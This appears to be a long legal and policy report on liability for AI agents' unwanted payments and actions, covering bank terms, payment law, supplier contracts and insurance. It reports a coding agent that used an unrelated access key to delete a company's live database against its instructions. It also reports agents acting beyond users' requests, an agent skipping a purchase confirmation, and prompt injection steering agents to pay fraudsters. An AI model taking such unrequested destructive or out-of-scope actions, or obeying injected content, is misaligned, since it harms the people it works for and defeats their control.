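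Under section 4A-211, a company can cancel a payment order without its bank's consent only if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act before it accepts the order by carrying it out. After that, the bank normally has to agree. Once the recipient's bank has also accepted the payment, cancellation is possible only in limited cases, such as unauthorised orders, duplicates and payments to someone not entitled to them. A wire usually arrives the same day, while a transfer through the Automated Clearing House, the network Patco used for its payroll, can take several days, as the Eastern District of Michigan explained. A company that restricts its agent to the slower method gains some time to notice a mistake.

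A customer should also report an unauthorised order within a reasonable time, and no later than 90 days after the bank notifies it of the payment. Missing this deadline costs the customer only the interest on its refund. If section 4A-205 would make the bank bear the loss from an error, a late report can cost the customer more, because the customer must compensate the bank for any loss the delay caused. Under section 4A-505, a customer that does not object within one year of the notification loses the right to object. These periods may well run even if the AI agent handles the company's email and files the bank's notices where nobody reads them.

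### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law puts more weight on whether the customer agreed to the payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, if the customer reports the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. A record that someone used the correct login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. The British regulations were written to implement a 2015 EU directive, so the EU's rules are much the same.

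Larger companies can waive much of this protection. In the UK, a business can agree to waive the rule on proof and the rule limiting its share of the loss, and to accept a deadline shorter than 13 months, unless it is a micro-enterprise (fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). The EU directive allows similar agreements with any customer who is not a consumer, although member states may protect micro-enterprises. Neither the UK rules nor the directive allows the parties to waive the duty to refund. But that duty may be worth little to a large company if the bank's terms set what counts as proof of consent and how much of the loss the customer bears.

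In the running example, a British bank would argue that the company had agreed to treat any order sent with the credential as its own. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), by the law firm Ashfords, argues instead that the question is whether the agent acted within the substance of its authority, even if the payment passed every technical check. By that standard the $60,000 payment was unauthorised. The company would still have to explain why it gave the agent a credential with a $250,000 limit, since a customer who breaks the account's security rules through gross negligence can be liable for the whole loss.

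Prompt injection can make it hard to tell whether a payment was authorised. Ashfords considers a payment easy to classify when a criminal has taken over the account, but harder when manipulated web content has led an agent to pay a fraudulent merchant. If the second payment counts as authorised, the duty to refund does not apply, and the company is in the same position as one whose employee fell for a scam. British banks must reimburse many victims of such scams, up to £85,000, but only if they are consumers, micro-enterprises or small charities. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account, which makes a false invoice with the wrong account number less likely to succeed. Businesses can opt out of this check when they send payments in batches.

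HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on July 14, notes that Britain's 2017 payment regulations predate AI agents. In Question 15, the Treasury asks how the regulations should adapt, and specifically whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. It does not say who should bear the loss, but it plans to let the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, replace the detailed rules on customer authentication with more flexible ones. The consultation closed on October 6 (Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026)).

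The most useful change would be to say whether an agent's payment counts as authorised when it passes the bank's checks but breaks the customer's instructions. Ashfords warns that customers would not trust AI agents if they had to bear every loss that the technical settings allowed, and that providers might find the service uneconomic if they had to cover every payment the customer didn't expect. One reasonable compromise would be to hold banks to any limit that the customer has given them in a form their systems can enforce, and to leave customers responsible for limits they gave only to the agent.

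The EU is replacing its 2015 directive with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. According to HM Treasury, the EU institutions had reached a provisional agreement on both by July 2026. The new rules still need formal adoption and a transition period. Until they apply, a European company whose agent sends an unwanted $60,000 must rely on whichever of the 2015 directive's protections it has not waived by contract.

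## The bank terms of autumn 2026: customers made answerable for their agents

While Britain and the EU were still revising their payment laws, several of the largest American banks changed their contracts. In October and November 2026 they told customers that anyone who let an AI agent into their account would have to bear the losses it caused. Federal law limits how far a bank can enforce such terms against consumers, but companies have less protection.

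### Agents inside customers' accounts

On October 22, 2026, Axios reported that major banks had detected unauthorised AI agents in customers' online accounts. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Axios reporter Madison Mills explains that many customers had given an agent their username and password. The banks had not vetted these agents, and their terms of service forbid customers to share a login this way.

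Some of the agents seemed to do things their users had not asked for, according to Civic Shout's *Tell Big Banks*. This is weak evidence, because the petition summarises the Axios report without giving the number of cases or the money lost. Banks also can't easily tell whether an agent did what its user asked. A bank can see that an agent moved $5,000 to a savings account elsewhere, but not what the customer told it to do.

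*Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) notes that banks began keeping agents out about a week before the Axios report. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the first restrictions. On October 14, Bank of America told CNBC that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. It wanted a person to approve any money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said on its quarterly results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts. Citi did not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though customers could still share read-only account information through certain data-sharing services. *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises the banks' shared position as letting outside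 agents view an account but not move money on their own.

A bank can block only the agents it recognises. An agent that uses the customer's password in an ordinary browser can look like the customer, which was also Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's shopping assistant. The new contract terms determine who bears the loss when an agent gets past the block.

### What the terms provide

JPMorgan changed the terms for its digital services on October 27, according to *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on the American banks. Under the new terms, third parties may not log in with a customer's details, and a customer who lets in an outside AI anyway accepts all the risks and losses, even if the agent does something the customer never intended. On the same day, Bank of America warned its customers not to give AI agents their login details. Citi and PNC changed their terms in the week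 of November 16, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24.

Wells Fargo put its rules on AI agents in a new Section 15, which *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes extensively. Any instruction from an AI agent counts as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". The bank accepts no duty to check the agent's authority, and Colliander adds that the customer is responsible even when the agent exceeds that authority. The bank also says it does "not monitor, screen, or review AI Agent activities". These terms apply even when someone has manipulated the agent, for example by prompt injection. The definition of an AI agent includes software that is not autonomous, so a program that pays the same bill every month could fall under it.

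Under these terms, the bank treats anything an agent does within its login permissions as the company's own instruction. If the login allows the agent to send $60,000 and it does, the company is treated as having sent the money. Wells Fargo's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states more mildly that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". A customer who read only the summary could easily think the bank would consider each case on its facts.

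Much of Section 15 extends to software a rule that Wells Fargo already applied to people. The May 21 version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) says that a customer authorises every transaction by the people it lets use the account, "including those you did not want or intend", until the customer has told the bank to stop and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act. Under that version, a company whose bookkeeper paid the wrong supplier would also have had little hope of a refund from the bank, but it could at least have sued or dismissed the bookkeeper.

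Citi's clause also counts everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report. The customer bears the loss even if the AI tool leaks the login details or a hacker breaks into it. This is harsher than a clause about an agent's mistakes, because a thief who uses a leaked password is not acting for the customer, and the leak may have happened at the AI firm, where the customer could not have prevented it. The part of Wells Fargo's section on manipulated agents instead covers a payment that the customer's own agent sends after being tricked.

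### Which terms reach business accounts

News reports on the new terms mostly refer to "customers" without separating people from companies. The distinction matters because the main federal protection covers only consumers.

Wells Fargo's terms apply to companies as well as individuals. The May version of the agreement already governed Wells Fargo Business Online, and Faisal reports that Section 15 applies to the bank's business channels too. The agreement also states that the federal limits on liability "do not apply to business accounts". But it does not cover every company that banks with Wells Fargo. The May version excluded any Wells Fargo website that has a separate online access agreement, so a large company that uses such a site would find its terms there instead.

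It is less clear whether the other banks' new terms apply to companies. Albu describes the October restrictions as limits on consumer accounts, and Bank of America spoke of consumer deposits. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) reports that Citi's November change concerns third-party agents on its online and mobile platforms, but doesn't establish whether corporate treasury accounts are included. A company that banks with Citi, JPMorgan, PNC or Citizens can't safely assume either that the new clauses bind it or that they don't.

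### Regulation E

Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic payments from consumers' accounts. It covers debit card purchases and most transfers through a banking app, but has traditionally not covered ordinary domestic wires. If a thief uses a lost or stolen card, the consumer normally bears no more than $50 of the loss if they tell the bank within two business days of discovering the card is missing. Reporting later can raise the limit to $500. A consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything taken after that. Carelessness does not raise these limits, so even someone who wrote the PIN on the card is still protected.

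The limits apply only to unauthorised transfers, which Regulation E defines as transfers that a person other than the consumer makes without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. However, if the consumer gave somebody the card or password, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. The official commentary applies this exception to a helper who exceeds their authority. A parent who lends a daughter a debit card to withdraw $100 bears the whole loss if she withdraws $800.

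A consumer whose AI agent overspends has no claim under Regulation E if the agent is in the same position as the daughter. Colliander reports that no court or regulator has decided whether it is.

A consumer might argue that the exception covers only a "person" and that software is not one. Agency law and the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Perplexity both support this. But the argument could hurt the consumer, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires a person other than the consumer. If the agent is a tool, the bank can reply that the consumer made the transfer, so the limits do not apply.

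The bank could instead argue that the person given access is the firm that runs the agent. A corporation is a person under Regulation E, and a customer who types a bank password into the firm's service has given the firm access. This seems the most natural way to apply the existing rule to AI agents, but it works less well when the agent runs on the customer's own computer and stores the password there.

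Consumers have a much better case when an outsider caused the payment. Suppose a hacker steals a password from an AI firm and uses it to empty an account. The hacker is a person, had no authority, and never received the password from the customer. Prompt injection is a harder case because the agent, which did have access, sent the money. The customer could argue that the attacker really made the transfer. The bank could answer that it can't tell a tricked agent from a badly instructed one, but that difficulty of proof doesn't make the payment authorised.

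### How far a contract can change the law

According to Colliander, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo both acknowledge in their terms that those terms are subject to the law. In the May version of its agreement, Wells Fargo promised to treat any term that conflicts with the law as modified to comply.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, forbids agreements in which a consumer gives up rights under it. A bank therefore can't make an unauthorised transfer authorised by calling it that in its terms. If the hacker's theft counts as unauthorised, Citi can't enforce its clause on hacked agents beyond the limits in Regulation E. A clause about an agent's own mistakes is probably easier to enforce, because it may only restate the exception for people to whom the customer gave access. The danger is that customers who read the clauses will assume they have no claim and never make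 one.

Companies cannot rely on Regulation E, but Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governed the dispute between Choice Escrow and its bank, limits the terms a bank can set for their accounts. Under section 4A-202(f), a bank and its customer generally cannot agree to change the conditions on which the bank can hold the customer to an unauthorised payment order. These conditions include a commercially reasonable security procedure and good faith.

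Suppose the company in the running example paid the first $60,000 by wire through Wells Fargo Business Online, and Article 4A governs. The company would argue that the agent broke a $10,000 limit and that Wells Fargo can't avoid the statute by deeming the payment authorised. The bank would reply that the company authorised all its agent's payments in advance when it accepted Section 15. The company has the better argument on this point, since otherwise any bank could escape the restriction with one sentence in its terms. But the company would probably still lose the $60,000, because the order passed the bank's security procedure.

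Section 15 therefore makes the most difference where the bank's checks were poor. In *Patco*, the court faulted the bank for not monitoring the risk scores its software produced. A bank that now tells customers it does not review their agents' payments may hope to avoid that criticism. But a company could cite that statement as evidence that the security procedure was inadequate for payments made by software.

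A clause like Section 15 has more force for payments outside Article 4A, such as debit card purchases, because a company usually has to rely on its bank contract and the payment network's rules.

A company should also check what it has agreed about second approvals. In the May version, Wells Fargo customers waive any two-signature requirement for electronic payments. Each authorised user can send an electronic transfer alone, so a rule that two directors must sign the company's cheques would not restrain its AI agent from making such transfers. The company would need to set up a separate approval step for them, of the kind that Choice turned down.

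### Proof of revocation

Wells Fargo's most disputed requirement applies when a customer stops using an agent. The customer must withdraw the agent's access in time, keep evidence that it did so and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible for whatever the agent does until the bank has been told. Wells Fargo appears to be the first bank to tie a customer's responsibility to such proof, according to a report in the trade newspaper American Banker that Colliander summarises.

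A Wells Fargo spokesperson said the reason for this is that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's authority outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when it happens. For example, if a customer switches the agent off in the AI firm's app, the login looks the same to the bank as it did before.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer did everything correctly and could prove that the agent had been ordered to stop, but the agent continued on its own. For a consumer, the answer depends mainly on whether the customer also told the bank. If the exception in Regulation E applies to the agent, it ends only when the customer notifies the bank, and the agent's later transfers are then unauthorised. The regulation does not require evidence that the customer revoked access elsewhere, so a bank that refused a refund for lack of such evidence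 would probably be demanding more than the law allows.

A company has no such rule to rely on. Suppose a finance manager disconnects the agent on Friday evening, the agent pays a supplier on Saturday through a session that is still open, and the manager tells the bank on Monday. Under Section 15, the company bears Saturday's payment, even if it can prove that the manager disconnected the agent on Friday. The manager should have notified the bank and changed the password on Friday. The bank's records would show the password change, which is better evidence than a screenshot from the AI firm's app, and the change might also have stopped the agent.

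### The banks' reasons and the objections to them

The banks' strongest argument is that they can't see what a customer has delegated. A bank that receives a payment order with the right password doesn't know whether the customer gave the agent a $100 limit or no limit at all. The customer chose the agent and wrote its instructions, so it seems reasonable for the customer to bear the loss when those instructions are badly worded. Bank of America also wants to avoid cases in which consumers can't trace money an agent has moved, and says it is working with the agents' providers on this.

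But the banks can find out more about their customers' agents. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo reserves the right to make customers register their agents. If it used that right and recorded a spending limit for each agent, it could enforce the limit and would know when an agent's access had ended. The argument from ignorance would then be much weaker. According to Beliūnas, some of the banks that are blocking agents are already helping Meta design an official way for agents to gain access.

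Colliander, citing Wired, reports a different objection from Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, that consumers approve a goal and not every click. Someone who asks an agent to find a better savings account hasn't considered each transfer, so it is somewhat artificial to treat them as having directly authorised each one. This is a good argument for requiring approval of individual payments, as Bank of America wants, but a less persuasive one for making the bank pay, because the customer could have used an agent that asks first.

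Critics also accuse the banks of favouring their own products. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, says they are locking out other firms' agents while building their own. Citi's new terms do not apply to Citi's AI agents. Wells Fargo's Section 15 also covers only third-party agents, but Wells Fargo separately makes customers responsible for what anyone they give account access does through the bank's own AI tools. It is unclear from the summary who pays if one of those tools makes a mistake by itself. Some difference in treatment is fair because a bank can test and correct its own software, but that should also make it harder for the bank to disclaim the software's errors.

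Banks could also lose a cheap source of funds. Many customers leave savings in accounts that pay little interest, and an agent could keep moving that money to whichever account paid the most. Albu reports that American lenders have raised this possibility with regulators. It could help explain why banks block agents altogether, but it explains the liability clauses less well, because moving savings to a better account usually causes no loss that anyone could claim. Few customers are affected for now. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at Forrester, says her firm's data show that most people don't know what agents are, though she considers it reasonable for banks to act early.

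### Regulators

Banks and regulators had time to prepare. The Consumer Bankers Association held a symposium on consumer protection in the fall of 2025, and its record of the event, *Agentic AI Payments*, includes a chapter on the gaps in existing law. But *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that the federal banking agencies excluded AI agents from their guidance in 2026. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach.

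California has since started to examine whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (December 8, 2026). The inquiry does not mean that the terms are unlawful.

Lawyers for financial firms expect disputes over AI agents to end in litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. A court ruling on whether an agent is a "person" under Regulation E could take years. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement lets the bank require private arbitration for most disputes, and customers waive the right to join a class action. They can still go to small claims court, but those decisions rarely guide other courts. A state investigation doesn't require a customer to sue, so California may well reach a view on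 these clauses before a court does.

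## PocketOS: recovering a loss from AI suppliers and insurers

If a contract binds the company and its bank will not refund the payment, the company may still have recourse, meaning a claim to recover the loss from someone else, most obviously the firms that supplied the AI agent or the company's own insurers. PocketOS is a small software company whose coding agent erased its live database in April 2026. The agent sent no money, but three suppliers were involved in the loss, and PocketOS also faced the question of which of them, if any, should pay.

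### How the database disappeared

PocketOS makes booking software, mainly for car rental firms. On Friday, April 24, it was using Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test copy of PocketOS's system when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data. It looked for an access key, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the volume with a single command. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. The fullest account of the incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

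PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web domains. Crane writes that he would never have stored it if he had known it could also delete data. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the key had the broadest access Railway offers, but that customers could also create keys for a single project or environment. Crane's complaint that every Railway key has unlimited power is therefore overstated. But Railway admits that its process for creating keys did not make the choice obvious, and the post describes no ordinary key limited to changing domains.

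When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that nobody had requested. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and can invent the reasons. Crane does confirm that the rules resemble those that Cursor and PocketOS had given the agent. Those instructions were clear, but the key still allowed the agent to carry out the deletion.

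### What came back and who paid

Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but the agent used an older method that deleted the volume immediately. The backups seemed to be gone too, and the latest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

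Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, made contact with Crane. By then the outage had lasted more than 30 hours. The data had been recoverable all along, so much of the harm came from the delay in discovering this.

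Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a key that had full permissions, but he acknowledged that the old route lacked the usual 48-hour delay. Railway has since added that delay to the route, begun delaying the deletion of backups, and promised to make each key's level of access clearer. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement about its part in the deletion.

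PocketOS and the rental firms bore the cost of their own lost time, and Railway bore the cost of the recovery. Crane had contacted lawyers before the data was recovered, but no supplier appears to have paid compensation. The recovery reduced the loss PocketOS could claim for, from three months of customer records to a weekend of disruption.

The law firm Hunton notes in *“Rogue” AI Agents* that the risk from an agent may arise in the model, the application, the hosting or the customer's own choice of permissions. All four contributed to PocketOS's loss. Anthropic's model produced the command, Cursor ran it, Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and PocketOS had left the key where the agent could find it. If PocketOS sued one supplier, that supplier could blame the other two and PocketOS itself.

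### What the suppliers' contracts promise

Cursor's business customers sign Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement*. PocketOS may have accepted different terms, but the version in force in October 2026 is a good guide to how a claim like PocketOS's would go.

PocketOS's best argument would rest on Anysphere's warranty that Cursor will "perform substantially in accordance with the Documentation". Crane quotes documentation describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that might destroy a live system, and they did not stop this one. Anysphere could answer that "can" is not a promise. It could also rely on a clause under which customers who let Cursor run code automatically, without confirming each step, accept all the risks, expressly including data loss. Crane does not discuss the setting for automatic running, though his account suggests that it was on.

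Even if PocketOS won on the warranty, Anysphere excludes liability for lost data, revenue and profits, whether direct or indirect. PocketOS could then claim little except perhaps the cost of its staff's time. A customer must also bring state-law claims within two years and federal claims within one.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offer even less, because they provide the service "as is", with no warranty about how well it will work. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding where a person should review the model's output. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement does warrant that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. This could help a company if the documentation promised a confirmation before every purchase and the agent skipped it, as OpenAI's Operator did when it bought eggs for a journalist.

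OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, contain the clearest clause on agents. Customers decide what "access, authority, and instructions" to give an agent, and are responsible for what it does on their behalf, including any transactions. They must set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. If a company does all this and its bank is Wells Fargo, the bank's terms still treat the payment as the company's own, so the company bears the loss under both contracts.

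An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody's liability to an outsider. Anysphere, Anthropic and OpenAI all give their business customers one, but only for claims that the product infringes intellectual property. It would not cover a supplier's demand for $120,000 under an unwanted software contract.

Customers also indemnify developers. Under the May 2025 agreement, a company must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to applications the company builds with OpenAI's models. If a supplier sued OpenAI over an order placed by such an application, the company could have to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages. The limit on damages does not apply to indemnities, so the company could owe OpenAI far more over that order than OpenAI could owe the company.

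### $24,000 of a $180,000 loss

Suppose the agent in the running example costs the company $24,000 a year, and the developer's terms cap damages at 12 months' fees. The agent has committed the company to pay $180,000 for software the company cannot use. Even if the company proves that the developer broke the contract, it can recover at most $24,000 and must bear the other $156,000.

It could easily recover less, because these caps count only what the customer paid in the 12 months before the loss. A company that pays monthly and has used the agent for only three months could recover no more than $6,000. Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, which apply to customers without a master agreement, use six months' payments instead. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the cap for a beta service is $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, so a company trying out a new purchasing feature in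 beta could recover almost nothing.

| Terms | Cap on damages | Most the company could recover after a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, master agreement | 12 months' payments | $24,000 |
| Anysphere, standard terms | Six months' payments or $100, whichever is more | $12,000 |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | 12 months' fees | $24,000 |
| Anthropic, beta services | 12 months' fees or $1,000, whichever is less | $1,000 |
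| OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | 12 months' payments | $24,000 |

The developer would probably also argue that the price of another firm's software is an indirect loss, which all these terms exclude. The company could reply that a purchasing agent exists to make purchases, so an unwanted purchase is the most direct loss it can cause. That reply seems right, but a court might reject it. The court would also deduct from any damages whatever the software was worth to the company.

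The liability caps in Anysphere's master agreement and OpenAI's agreement have an exception for gross negligence, which generally means extreme carelessness. A developer might be grossly negligent if it knew that its agent regularly ignored spending limits but told customers that the agent followed them. A single unexplained error would not be enough. Even if the exception applies, Anysphere's agreement still excludes liability for lost data and profits. Anthropic's terms have no exception for gross negligence, but California law, which governs them for most customers, does not let a contract limit liability for deliberate injury.

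Developers can reasonably argue for a cap because they cannot see what access a customer has given the agent, and a customer with full protection would have less reason to restrict that access. But a cap of 12 months' fees is very low. If one customer in a hundred lost $180,000 each year, full compensation would cost an average of $1,800 per customer, or 7.5% of the $24,000 price. A developer could charge for that and require customers to set a spending limit in return.

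Hunton advises buyers to compare the liability terms with what the agent can do, and argues that a vendor should not sell agents as ready for business use while disclaiming meaningful responsibility for unauthorised actions. A customer paying $24,000 a year may lack the bargaining power to change the standard terms. It would probably do better to ask for one specific promise, such as a higher liability cap for orders that exceed a limit set in the developer's own software. The developer can control that risk, and the audit log would show whether the limit failed.

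### Negligence and financial loss

A company can also sue in negligence, which does not require a contract and so matters most against the developer of the underlying model. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so its contract for the tool was with Anysphere. Anysphere's master agreement disclaims warranties on behalf of its model providers, but it caps damages only for the two parties and their affiliates. A customer could therefore argue that the cap does not protect Anthropic.

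The main obstacle is that courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The financial effects of a careless act can spread almost without limit, far beyond the people it injures. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their lost income from the gas company, even though the loss was easy to foresee.

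Courts are also reluctant to let a party use a negligence claim to escape a contract, so if a company and a developer have agreed who bears a financial loss, a judge will usually hold them to that agreement. Anthropic's commercial terms expressly apply the cap to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract.

The $180,000 commitment is a purely financial loss, so the company would probably lose a claim against a model developer with which it had no contract. PocketOS would have a slightly better case because the agent destroyed data it owned, although American courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The rental firms are in the weakest position because they had no contract covering the database with Cursor, Anthropic or Railway, and lost only time and business. Their natural claim is against PocketOS, under whatever terms it gave them.

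There are exceptions. Jake Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss from Air Canada because he had relied on false information that the airline gave him directly. A company might similarly sue a developer for falsely assuring it, in a sales pitch, that an agent could not exceed its budget. A copy of the pitch would help the company prove its claim.

#### What AB 316 changes

If PocketOS sued under California law, AB 316 would bar Anysphere and Anthropic from arguing in their defense that the agent deleted the volume autonomously.

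The AI suppliers could still argue that others were at fault because a key gave excessive access and the host did not ask for confirmation. AB 316 does not create a new right to compensation for financial loss or override a cap in a contract. It also applies to companies that use AI, so PocketOS could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense if a rental firm sued it.

A Cursor customer might not get even this much help. Anysphere's agreement applies Texas law to disputes, including tort claims, and requires them to be heard in courts in two Texas counties. A Californian customer would first have to persuade a Texas court to apply the California statute anyway.

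California sued OpenAI in 2026 over an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The case could clarify what a developer owes for its AI's actions.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

European law makes it easier to sue the maker of defective software, but mainly for consumers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

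Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. They can recover for death, personal injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes, even if the owner also uses that data privately. Financial loss alone does not give rise to a claim.

If an AI agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person could claim the cost of restoring them under the directive, unless a free backup existed, in which case they would have no material loss. A European company in PocketOS's position could claim nothing, because it is not a natural person and its database is professional data. The company with the $180,000 contract could not claim either, because it is not a natural person and its loss is purely financial. A self-employed trader who bought the same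 software would be a natural person, but still could not claim, because the loss would be purely financial.

The directive may affect businesses mainly as defendants. A manufacturer that builds another firm's AI into its product can be liable to a consumer injured by a defect in that AI. It may then seek a contribution from the AI's developer, but if the developer is a small firm, the manufacturer may have waived that right in their contract.

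The directive bars manufacturers from excluding their liability to injured people by contract, so a cap of 12 months' fees would not bind a consumer with a valid claim. Companies lack this protection and must rely on their contracts and on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

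### What ordinary insurance covers

A company that cannot recover from its suppliers may turn to its insurers. Commercial policies usually cover specified causes of loss, and insurers defined most of those causes with people in mind. A policy may cover a $60,000 payment if a thief caused it but not if the agent made it by mistake.

#### Crime policies

A commercial crime policy typically covers theft by employees, computer fraud and forged instructions to a bank. In the running example, nobody stole anything, the agent is not an employee, the supplier was honest, and the payment went to the firm the agent had chosen. So a crime insurer would almost certainly refuse the claim.

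Prompt injection gives the company a better claim because it involves a real thief. But many policies require a "fraudulent entry" of data into the company's computer system, or something similar, and courts have read such phrases differently. In *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), healthcare providers with valid access had submitted false claims to a health insurer's computer system. New York's highest court held that the policy covered entry by hackers, not false information from authorised users. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld cover for about $4.8 million that employees had wired to thieves. The thieves had sent emails with code that made the company's email system display a false sender.

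Hidden text that takes control of an agent resembles the code in *Medidata*, because it changes how the company's own software behaves. If the agent accepts an ordinary false invoice as genuine, the case is closer to *Universal American*. Some policies cover such deception separately as "social engineering fraud", but often with a much lower limit. The wording may also require that the thief deceived an employee, which would be a problem if only the agent read the invoice.

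The agent's legal status could help the company in one respect. In *Aqua Star v. Travelers* (2018), a seafood importer lost more than $700,000 after a hacker sent it false bank details. An employee had entered the details in the company's system, and the policy excluded losses resulting from data entered by "a natural person" with authority to use that system. An AI agent is not a natural person, so the exclusion would not apply if the agent entered the details itself. The insurer could reply that the exclusion covers indirect causes and that an employee gave the agent its access. Banks can make much the same argument under section 4A-203 of the Uniform Commercial Code.

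#### Cyber and professional policies

Cyber insurance typically pays for restoring data and for income lost during an outage. It fits PocketOS's loss better than a crime policy, but many cyber policies pay only if a security failure, such as unauthorised access, caused the loss. PocketOS had installed the agent itself and the key was valid, so an insurer could argue that there was no security failure. Broader policies also cover accidental deletion or an unplanned system failure. Cover for lost income often starts only after a waiting period of eight to twelve hours, which an outage of more than 30 hours would exceed.

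A cyber policy is less likely to cover the $180,000 contract, because no system failed and no data disappeared. Cyber policies that cover lost money usually do so in a section on cybercrime, with conditions like those in a crime policy.

Professional liability insurance covers claims by clients that the insured did its work badly. It would be the natural policy for PocketOS to use if a rental firm sued over the lost weekend. It would also suit an accounting firm whose agent sent a client's money to the wrong place, unless the policy excluded lost funds. It would not help the company in the running example, which harmed no client and still owes $120,000 for software it bought. Liability insurers generally do not pay their customers' contractual debts.

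### AI exclusions and AI policies

If a policy does not mention AI, the company can at least argue that the usual wording covers what its software did. Insurers have begun to prevent that argument by excluding AI explicitly. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. They rarely cover an unwanted purchase, so the exclusions make little difference to the $180,000 example.

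The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an exclusion that could matter more. It is intended for professional liability and directors' liability policies, and removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI. An accounting firm with that exclusion could lose its cover for a mistaken payment because an agent had prepared it, even if an employee then approved it. A company should check for such wording at each renewal and tell the insurer that it uses agents to make payments. An insurer that learns this only after a loss may try to cancel the policy on the ground that the application was inaccurate.

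Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, which is backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy for losses from AI tools that perform worse than they did when Armilla assessed them. The policy would suit a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. It is a less natural fit for a purchasing agent that exceeds its limits one time in 100, for example by signing a three-year contract, if it did so just as often in testing.

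A company that wants protection from that single error needs a policy that expressly covers purchases and payments its own software makes outside written limits, even without fraud, hacking or a decline in the software's performance. The insurer will probably ask what those limits are, whether anything outside the agent enforces them, and who approves exceptions. A company whose only safeguard is a sentence in the agent's instructions may find such cover expensive or unavailable.

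## A purchasing agent with limits, approvals and logs: a worked design

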